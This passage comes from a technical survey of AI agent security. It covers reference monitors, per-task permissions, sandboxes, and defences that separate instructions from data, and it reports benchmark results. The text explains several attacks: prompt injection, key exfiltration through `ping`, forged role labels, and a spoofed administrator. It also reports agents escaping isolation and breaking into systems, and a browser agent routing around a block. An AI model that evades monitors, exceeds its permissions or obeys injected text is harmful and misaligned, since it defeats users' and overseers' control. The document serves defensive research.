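where the terms on the left are the delays before people see the warning, decide and stop the agent, and t_harm is the time the agent takes to do the damage. The public documents mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If a harmful change could reach the company's live systems in 20 minutes, even an instant decision would come too late. A more accurate monitor with the same delay would not help.

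Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With STECA, which looks for gaps in an organisation's stated plans, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may well have given someone this authority without saying so publicly. With FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine, they identified ways good controls could weaken over time. For example, a company might install a new model while its monitor is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may look for confirmation of that explanation in the code. And as the agent writes more of the tests, its mistakes can become part of the standard for judging its later work.

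They conclude that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems. That is clearly true of the lack of authority to stop. But tests could reveal part of the problem with reviewers by comparing how many errors people catch in code with and without the model's explanation.

The researchers had no access to a company's operations and did not confirm that any of these candidate risks occurs. They did not rank the risks because they lacked data on frequency and severity. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could have influenced what they considered.

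*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this last difficulty by applying STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. Altering a description is an attack, so a company that uses such a tool also needs a threat model for it.

### Where each method falls short

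STPA can miss routes that attackers exploit because its diagrams show only commands and feedback. The invisible image in the ChatGPT case was a side effect of displaying an answer, so an analyst who drew only the intended controls could easily leave it out. The analyst could also miss the timing of a shared cache for the same reason. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, but an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor would violate that assumption.

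Threat modelling is weaker at finding delays, omissions and gradual changes, because an analyst who follows an attacker's path has little reason to consider an email that nobody sent. It can also lead a company to add controls without considering their effect on ordinary work. If Ruth has to approve 60 actions a day, she may stop reading them, and the approval step will then stop few harmful actions, even if it looked strong on the diagram.

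The two analyses can share one list of losses, and a company can use each to check the controls that the other recommends. The list of approved recipients came from threat modelling, but the STPA table shows how it could delay a contract. Ruth's employer could let a second person approve new addresses quickly. That solves the deadline problem but gives the rival someone else to deceive, so the new step needs a threat model too.

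## Permissions and isolation enforced outside the model

A list of approved recipients protects the Halden contract only if some component checks every outgoing email against the list. That component, called a reference monitor, has to sit between the model and the tools, where nothing the model writes can change it.

### How a monitor handles a tool call

Suppose the model answers Ruth's request with a line that calls the email tool, giving Tom's address and the latest draft. Without a monitor, the software would run the call at once. With one, the call goes through five steps:

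1. **Request.** The software holds the call and passes the monitor the tool's name, its arguments and the user's identity. The identity comes from Ruth's login, since anyone could type her name into an email.
2. **Policy lookup.** The monitor finds the rules for this tool and any facts they need, such as the approved addresses.
3. **Decision.** It allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.
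4. **Execution.** If the monitor allows the call, ordinary code sends the email. If not, nothing leaves, and the model usually receives a message explaining the refusal so that it can try something else.
5. **Log.** The software records the request, the decision and the result, so that someone can later establish what happened and which rule applied.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to decide whether to allow a tool call. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet a condition, for example that the recipient is on a given list. The monitor checks the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones. It blocks any call that matches neither, which is the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

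Some rules depend on what happened earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result, and which earlier ones may have influenced each. FORGE can therefore stop a coding agent from publishing its work until security scans have covered every recent edit. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which every evaluation finishes and gives one definite answer. In tests with customer-service agents, the check typically took less than a millisecond.

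FORGE guarantees that a call the rules forbid will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. A program that opened its own network connection, without using the tools or web libraries that FORGE watches, would break the first condition. The rules must also be right, because FORGE will enforce a bad policy as written.

An attacker could also write text to fool a second model acting as the monitor, although such a model would cope better with requests that nobody foresaw. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written injections got four models to misuse their tools in 90.55% of cases on average when the agent decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when it planned first. These rates are far too high for a component that makes the final decision, though the study predates Opus 5,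 which might do much better.

### Permissions for one task at a time

On Android, the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, and each app's developer chooses the ones the app needs. This works because most apps do the same few things every day, and a reviewer can examine the code to see whether a permission is necessary. An agent has no developer who can choose its permissions in this way, because a user may ask it for anything. A fixed policy broad enough for all of the user's requests would let the agent send email even when the user had asked only for a summary.

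Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with GitLab, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems, called issues. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. It doesn't need access to anything else in GitLab or to the other sites where the user is logged in.

The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent still has to read the discussion but no longer needs to write in it. If it kept the earlier permission, an instruction that a stranger planted in the comments could make it post in the user's name.

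By this time the agent has opened the issue, so those comments may be in the text that the software passes to the model. If a model chose the new permissions by reading all of that text, someone could expand them by writing in a comment that summaries require access to the project's settings. Clearing the text first would prevent this, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. Another option is to derive the permissions from the user's two requests alone and use the rest of the text only for doing the work.

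That is enough for issue 745, because the agent's needs are clear from the request, but not for the main example in *Progent*, in which a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to look up that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted on Slack. The agent now legitimately needs more permissions, but the evidence for this is text that somebody else wrote, and one of the recent messages could contain an injected request for still more.

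Shi and colleagues let a model propose the new policy but not adopt it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the proposal P′ with the current policy P, and P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Permissions can therefore shrink automatically, but expanding them requires approval. Changing "may message Alice" to "may message Eve" counts as an expansion, even though both policies allow one recipient, because the old policy did not allow messages to Eve. An injected instruction may cause the model to propose an extra permission, but the permission takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

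### The semantic gap in web browsers

Rules about tool calls are easiest to write when each tool does one recognisable thing, such as sending an email. A browser agent instead clicks, types and scrolls, and a click at the same point on the screen can open a message on one page and delete it on another. A rule about clicks therefore does little to control which of these actions the agent takes. This is a *semantic gap*, a difference between the terms people use to describe a policy and the terms software can enforce.

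Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, encountered the gap when they blocked an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News. The agent searched for the site and clicked on the result instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents by design look for other routes after a refusal. Even without an attacker, a well-behaved agent is therefore quite likely to find the holes in a policy just by trying to finish its job.

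CELLMATE controls the web requests that the browser sends to a site's server. Different clicks can lead to the same purchase, but the browser normally makes the purchase by sending a request to a recognisable address. The website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists such requests and labels each with its meaning, such as "view cart" or "place order". The site's developers, or another trusted party, write policies using these labels.

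When the user gives the agent a task, a model selects the smallest set of policies the task needs. It receives only the user's words and the policy descriptions, so a malicious page cannot influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then checks each request against it. If the user does not say which site to use, the agent gets no access.

A limit of $50 per order would still let the agent place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also limit the number of orders. On Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order, so the extension has to save the total before the page disappears. If the agent has just changed a quantity, the extension must first wait for the total to update.

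The team tested the selection step with three models on 209 tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of the tasks for every type of website. In the shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, the kind of mistake the user's confirmation is supposed to catch.

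To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that acted as a completely hijacked agent would, for instance by deleting a project or adding an attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12, and pages took 7% to 15% longer to load. The scripts test enforcement better than a few injections that the model might have ignored. But the team chose goals that the active policies prohibited, and those policies were coarser than the ideal one for issue 745. For a similar commenting task, the agent had permission to read and write GitLab issues. CELLMATE does not check the content of comments, so a hijacked agent with that permission could have posted confidential information.

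The method also depends on each website having a complete sitemap. Without one, the user has roughly the protection of an ordinary browser agent. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covered 51 functions. CELLMATE does not yet interpret WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

### From a wish in English to a formal rule

CELLMATE's model chooses among policies that people wrote in advance. Many tasks have no such policy, so someone has to turn an ordinary sentence into rules. Suppose a firm decides, "Don't send confidential drafts outside the firm unless a partner has agreed." Software can enforce this only if the rules specify which drafts are confidential, whether a lawyer the firm has hired counts as outside it, and whether a partner's approval of last month's draft also covers today's.

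A language model can write the rules, but it may leave out a condition or invent one. FORGE's developers recommend checking that every requirement in the original has at least one rule, and that every rule has a basis in the original. Other software can look for rules that contradict each other. These checks would probably catch a missing partner but are less likely to catch a wrong assumption about the hired lawyer, because the rule would still look like an accurate translation.

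*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a stricter test called *mutual entailment*. Let N be the instruction in natural language and P the formal policy. They pass if, for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s.

If P permits something that N forbids, the policy has a security hole. If P forbids something that N permits, the agent is less useful than it should be.

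A computer can work out the right-hand side, but the left-hand side often has no definite answer. Two partners could read the same sentence and disagree about the hired lawyer. A model could give a verdict, but that verdict would also be uncertain, so it would not prove that N and P agree. The paper therefore suggests working towards weaker tests. Designers could first fix the meanings of words such as "sensitive", restrict how people phrase instructions, or limit how far the policy may depart from the original. All three are still open research problems.

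In the meantime, the firm could decide a random sample of real cases by hand and compare its answers with the policy's. If the two disagree in 5% of cases, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no disagreements, and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. Checking a sample this way would catch most mistakes that affect everyday work, but could easily miss the rare ones that an attacker looks for.

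### Protection gained and usefulness lost

Any policy strict enough to stop attacks will probably also stop some legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. The agent used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They tested each setting five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases. In all four settings below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defence that adds little overhead.

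| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools a model selects beforehand | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on where each action and its target came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict rules on information flow | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

Further down the table, each added protection prevents fewer attacks and reduces the agent's completion of ordinary tasks more. Limiting the tools lowers task completion by about 10 percentage points and successful attacks by 11. FORGE's rules on origins lower task completion by another 11 points and successful attacks by 2.2. The strictest policy lowers task completion by 29 more points and successful attacks by only 0.3, which is hard to justify for this agent. A bank might still accept the policy in the third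 row, because limiting tools alone cannot stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a payment the agent is allowed to make.

Shi and colleagues report a better trade-off between security and usefulness on the same benchmark. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they say the agent remained about as useful as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The two teams' results are not directly comparable because their undefended agents had quite different attack success rates.

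In the main experiments, the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% also doesn't measure the benefit of the solver's check. The protection must have come from the model that wrote the policies, which usually did not propose what the attacker wanted. A policy written once, from the user's request alone, already reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero with a person reviewing the policies, but the experiment assumed that this reviewer was careful about security and would reject a malicious address.

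Enforcement does not always make an agent less useful. FORGE's developers also tested it on simulated customer service, where an airline's or a shop's rules for refunds and bookings were known in advance. Averaged over three models, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When an agent tried to break a rule, the monitor blocked the action and explained why, and the agent often corrected itself. The results suggest that much of the loss on AgentDojo came from rules that fit the tasks badly, and that enforcement interferes less with completing tasks when a company has detailed written procedures.

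### A permission that was too broad

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. In 2025 Rehberger showed that an instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them with `ping`. The command looks up the other computer's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker.

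Whoever allowed `ping` was probably thinking of its usual purpose, but the permission covered every destination and every task, including those unrelated to networks. This is another example of the semantic gap, since the rule allowed a command by name and the harm came from one of its side effects. A narrower rule could have allowed `ping` only for a few named computers.

### Human approval

Another safeguard would be to ask the user to approve each action. This helps only if the user reads the request and understands what approving it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. People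 file such reports after something has gone wrong, so the counts do not measure how often approval prevents harm.

A short command may show the user very little about what it will do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever `setup.py` contains. Yet according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a single line with the raw command.

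People also pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless. If Ruth answered 60 prompts a day and one in 10,000 was malicious, she would meet a malicious one about every 167 working days. By then she would have clicked "allow" thousands of times without harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A product that relaxed its rules because a user always said yes could be rewarding careless approval.

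Asking users for approval less often should help preserve their attention. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step, but a plan made before the agent has read anything may have to change. Telling users whether they can undo an action would also help them focus on the ones they can't.

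A prompt about a single action can also hide the combined effect of several actions. Reading a confidential draft and commenting on a public page are each normal, but together they could leak the draft. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an interface that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. This would give Ruth a reason to refuse the comment, as long as the software had recorded where the comment's contents came from.

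### Sandboxes, outbound traffic and shared services

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits a program and everything it starts. A monitor that checks tool calls receives only a command such as `python3 setup.py`, whereas a sandbox controls which files the script can open and which computers it can contact. The script cannot read secret keys kept outside the sandbox, even if a tired user approved running it.

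An agent may still need a key to use an online service. The monitor can keep the key and add it to each approved outgoing request, as FORGE can, so that neither the model nor any script it runs ever has a copy.

Outbound traffic needs its own limits. Developers commonly block all direct connections and let the agent reach the outside only through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved destinations. The block has to include name lookups, or a command like `ping` can get around it. An agent can also leak data through an approved destination. For example, if it is allowed to post on GitLab, it can publish a secret there. The proxy can reduce this risk by allowing downloads from a site but not uploads, if the task permits.

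Services that several sandboxes share also need limits. If a package server will fetch from any address or store any file for an agent, it is part of the trusted computing base, even if no one designed it for that role.

A company could instead offer a read-only copy of packages that it has already checked. This would close both routes, but someone would have to add each missing package by hand. Shared memory can create the same problem inside a single product. Palumbo and colleagues found that shared memory let information cross a trust boundary in OpenClaw, a personal agent that works across several messaging services, and they wrote rules for FORGE to block this.

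### Whether capable models will break out

Some critics of this approach expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a flaw in whatever confines it. In July 2026, with no outside attacker directing them, OpenAI's agents escaped isolation during internal test runs and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that familiar principles explain the failure. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but a shared package service could make requests on their behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The runs could communicate through storage on the same service, which violated secure information flow. The access agents had for fetching packages also let them reach the wider internet, which violated least privilege. The paper concludes that the incident shows a need for better implementation, not that containment is hopeless.

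The reply refutes the claim that this incident proves containment impossible. All three faults have conventional remedies, and the agents did not face the full set of defences because OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards for the tests. But almost any escape would fit the same diagnosis, because mediation is by definition incomplete whenever an agent finds a way round the monitor. Identifying the broken principle afterwards is therefore weak evidence that engineers can satisfy it beforehand in a large system, against an agent that is good at finding flaws. The paper accepts that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

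Better evidence would come from giving capable agents plenty of time and a strong incentive to defeat a well-built monitor. The experiments with CELLMATE, FORGE and Progent did not do this. Their attackers tried to get forbidden actions past the rules or talk a model into loosening them, but did not search for bugs in the monitor itself. An agent that finds such bugs easily reduces the work an attacker must do, though the company can use the same ability to find and fix them first.

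Explicit rules at least make failures easier to learn from, because engineers can see which rule allowed an action, correct that rule and check the new version against a specification.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the agent has to do. An assistant that only searches Ruth's files and emails approved recipients can have a small monitor and no other connections, which leaves even a very capable model little to attack. An agent that installs software, runs its own programs and uses shared servers needs far more machinery around it, and a flaw in any part may let it escape.

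## Separating instructions from data

Monitors and sandboxes limit the harm an agent can do after a stranger's email has misled it. A more direct remedy would be to make the model read the email without treating any of it as a request. Engineers have solved two older problems of this kind, one in processors and one in databases.

### Two separations that worked

A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. Early buffer overflow attacks exploited this by placing machine instructions in the input, then making the processor jump to them. Modern systems prevent this with a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), which allows a region of memory to be writable or executable but never both. The attacker's input lands in a writable region, where the NX (no-execute) bit stops the processor from running it.

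The second problem is *SQL injection*, named after the language programs use to query most databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types into the gap in "find contracts where the client is '…'". Typing "Halden" returns the Halden contracts, but a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by some SQL can end the name early and add a condition that matches every contract.

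A *parameterised query*, also called a prepared statement, sends the query and the name separately. The database first works out the structure of the query with a placeholder in the gap. It then receives the name and only compares it with the names it has stored. If S(q, v) is the structure of query q when the visitor supplies the value v, then

S(q, v) = S(q) for every v.

When a database keeps instructions separate from data, it treats any SQL an attacker types into a client-name field as a name to search for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

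In both cases, the system decides what counts as an instruction without examining the meaning of the input. It stores that decision where the input cannot change it and enforces it every time.

### One stream of tokens

Chat software does label the parts of a prompt, with special tokens that mark where the system prompt, the user's words and a tool's results begin. But these labels are just more tokens in the stream. If i stands for the instructions and d for the data, the model calculates

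P(next token | i, d)

from all the tokens together. Nothing in this calculation limits how far d can shift the probabilities. It has to shift them somewhat, because a summary of an email would be useless if it did not depend on the email. Training can make a model likely to use d in the right way, but it does not provide a guarantee "for every d" like the one for database queries.

For this reason, David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it suggests that a complete fix exists. He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges for him. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

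### How researchers tested the defences

Many researchers have still tried to separate instructions from data inside the model or with a second model beside it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but those evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

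Their attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing text, scoring how well it worked, and using the best attempts to write new ones. One version adjusted tokens with gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers. Another trained a model to write attacks by rewarding its successes, and a third had a model rewrite promising earlier attempts. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

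The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break a defence, however much effort it took. We can therefore learn little from the results about work factor (how much effort an attacker needs). The trained attacker made 160 attempts per case, five in each of 32 sessions. A service that locked accounts after a few suspicious inputs would interrupt these attempts, but the rival could buy the same office assistant and practise on his own mailbox before he wrote to Ruth.

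### Marking the data

The defences that are easiest to deploy change only the prompt. *Spotlighting* uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Some of the successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task did not help.

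Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, includes a short policy in its agent software telling the model that tool results can supply facts but not instructions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the policy reduced the attack success rate on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for another open model, Inkling 1T. Beam's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 1 percentage point, while Inkling's did not change.

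That is a large benefit for a few lines of text, but all 949 attacks used the same template, and the report cautions that the results do not cover attackers who adapt. Five of the eleven tested models already resisted this template more than 99% of the time without the policy, so it is now too weak to reveal much about the best models.

### Ranking instructions by source

Another approach is to train the model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a model without this training to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with the full powers of the operating system. It proposes that models follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI's current scheme ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the developer, the user and tool results.

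The training data consists largely of invented conflicts. For example, the user might ask for a summary of an email that tells the model to forward a contract. The developer first trains the model to imitate answers that summarise the email without forwarding the contract, then rewards it for producing such answers itself. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking from three levels to five and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

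This training makes the labels useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models also learn to trust them from ordinary chat records, in which the assistant nearly always obeys the system prompt. If the office assistant saves a sentence from the rival's email as a note and later copies it into the system prompt, the training makes the model more likely to obey it. Attackers have also forged labels inside tool results. The code that assigns labels and removes forged ones is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

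Ranking did not stop a determined attacker either. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. That model found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to follow the ranking. In one case, a targeted model treated part of a search result as its own earlier reasoning.

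### Fine-tuning a model to ignore marked data

StruQ, a defence from 2024, comes closest to imitating a parameterised query. It reserves special tokens to mark where data begins and ends, and a filter removes these tokens from any untrusted text, so an attacker cannot simply type one. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that the developers then train a model on examples where it follows a legitimate instruction and examples where it has to ignore an instruction in the marked data.

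The filter is ordinary code and can enforce its rule exactly, but the defence fails in the model's learned response to the marks. Known handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against StruQ, but attacks that used the model's gradients succeeded about 60% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in every case they tried, often with text that resembled a system prompt. *LocalAlign* (2026) also tests attacks with fake delimiters, which are meant to affect the model in the same way as the reserved tokens without being identical to them.

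*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains on pairs of answers. For a prompt x that contains an injection, let y₊ be an answer to the user's request and y₋ the answer the attacker wants. Training increases

log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)

compared with the same difference in the original model. The model thus learns to prefer y₊ as well as to produce it. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, this lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.7% to 87.6%. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of Meta-SecAlign, the success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones.

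### Detecting injected text

A detector examines text before the main model receives it and blocks anything that resembles an injection. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Three were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other three.

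Many of the successful texts had no obvious sign of an attack, including one that resembled an office notice about a record-keeping policy. A detector strict enough to block it would also block real notices, and these detectors already raised more false alarms than the other kinds of defence. David C also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

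MELON checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results, not the user. Attacks still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, using text that caused the harmful call only in the run with the user's original request.

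Detectors still stop careless attackers and are easy to add. They can also alert an operator while an attacker is experimenting, which is one reason David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, which gained little protection from training on a fixed set of attacks. Searching for new attacks during training made them more robust, but only against the kinds of attack the search covered. Two projects from 2026 apply this method to prompt injection.

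*SecPO* (2026) reports making a small Llama model much more resistant to adaptive attacks than Meta-SecAlign did, while the average score on six ordinary benchmarks stayed at about 47%. Its developers then reused the attacks they had generated to train the much larger Qwen3.6-27B.

Working on a far larger scale, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and a defender when it resisted and finished its task. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks GPT-Red found. In a later exercise using scenarios from outside the training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from an earlier contest. On sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues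 write that robustness "remains far from solved".

On an outside benchmark, however, GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security reproduces, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, and the two tests measure success differently. Even so, GPT-5.6 would probably have improved more if it had become more robust to attacks in general. It may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack more than other styles. Opus 5's far lower rate on the same benchmark shows that current models can do much better.

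The contest whose attacks OpenAI reused also gives the best evidence about human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks grew steadily until the end of the contest, so contestants were still finding ways to attack the models.

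Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Real attackers usually would not have this information. But participants had only one message to persuade the agent. The models are also older than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade a separation that depends on the model. The evidence so far fits this conjecture but cannot prove it. Failed attacks, however many, also cannot guarantee that a separation holds for every possible input, and none of these training methods comes with a proof that it does.

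### Why agents need some outside instructions

Even a perfect separation would make agents less useful, because they often need to follow instructions that the user did not write. To use a new calendar tool, an agent has to read the tool's documentation and follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues return to the GitLab example, in which a user asks for a summary of issue 745. If the page lists another issue as a dependency, a good agent will read and summarise both, so the page changes what the agent does in a way the user welcomes.

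A prompt injection uses the same ability. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish it from legitimate use by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Reading a linked issue changes the task only slightly and serves the user's request, whereas posting the project's keys on a public page is a large change that does not serve it. Many cases are less clear. An installation guide may tell a coding agent to download a program, and the download could be something the user needs or part of an attack.

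Tests measure this drawback only if their tasks require the agent to follow outside instructions. Reflection's policy requires the model to ignore any instructions in tool results. Its small effect on AgentDojo does not show how well an agent would install software from a guide under that policy.

### The comparison with scripts on web pages

Web browsers face a similar problem. A news site's page may load scripts from an advertising company and a video service, so the reader's browser runs code that neither the reader nor the site wrote. Browsers restrict what this code can do. The table lists four restrictions that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, each with a possible counterpart for agents.

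| Browser restriction | What it does | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Limits which outside scripts a page can load | A list of sources whose instructions the agent may follow |
| Same-origin policy | Limits which page data a script from elsewhere can read | Calendar documentation can affect only calendar calls |
| Sandboxed frame | Isolates outside content from the rest of the page | A separate model with no tools reads the content |
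| Subresource Integrity | Blocks a script that has changed since the developer approved it | A checksum for each tool's documentation |

Engineers could build the last one today, although a checksum can only detect changes to the documentation and can't show that the original was harmless. The first two are harder to build because agents lack two things that browsers have.

The first is reliable *provenance*, a record of where something came from. A browser usually loads a script from a specific address over a connection that verifies the site's identity. An agent may receive a web page as one block of text that mixes the site owner's words with advertisements and strangers' comments, and the page's address does not show who wrote each sentence.

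The second is a dependable sandbox. Once the calendar documentation is in the prompt, nothing inside the model limits its influence to calendar calls. Ranking instructions only makes other effects less likely. A monitor outside the model can block calls, but to enforce this limit it would need a record of which text led to each call. CaMeL, an agent design that separates planning from reading untrusted text, is meant to provide this control from outside the model.

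David C repeats a simpler rule from an online discussion, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. After reading the rival's email, Ruth's assistant could do only what the rival could do, so it could not open the Halden contract. The rule is easy to understand and would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from answering an honest client's email with a file that only Ruth can open.

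A website's owner decides which scripts to include, whereas a user often gives an agent an incomplete task and expects it to find the missing instructions. A company could allow only tool documentation that its staff have reviewed, much as Android discourages apps from loading new code while they run. That is practical for an office assistant with a dozen tools, but not for an agent that has to use whatever websites it finds.

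### False information without an instruction

Suppose the rival instead sends Ruth an email that contains no instructions, only the statement "Tom's new address is tom@halden-legal.example." The next day, Ruth asks the assistant to send Tom the latest draft of the contract. The assistant finds the new address and sends the draft there, so the rival gets the contract even though the assistant followed only Ruth's instructions.

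Perfect separation would not prevent this, and classical forms of separation have the same limit. A parameterised query will still store a false address, and W⊕X does not stop an attacker from overwriting an account number that a legitimate program then uses. Reflection's policy explicitly lets tool results supply values such as file paths, because an agent could not do most tasks without them.

False information about who sent a message can also undermine a ranking of sources. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, which took messages from customers and set the prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It invented details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

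A list of approved recipients would stop the draft from going to Tom's supposed new address, and a login check would expose the false administrator. Neither would help if the rival's email misstated the contract's notice period and the assistant repeated the error in a summary for Ruth. To catch the error, the assistant would have to check the claim against a source the rival cannot edit, such as the contract.

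## Tracking information through a system that contains a model

If an assistant repeats a stranger's false notice period, the software around it can limit the harm if it has recorded where the figure came from. It could warn Ruth or refuse to copy the figure into a contract. *Information flow control* (IFC) keeps such records. It labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before a tool acts or data leaves the system. A permission check controls whether the assistant may open the payroll file, whereas IFC also controls where the salaries may go afterwards.

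### Labels and the rule for combining them

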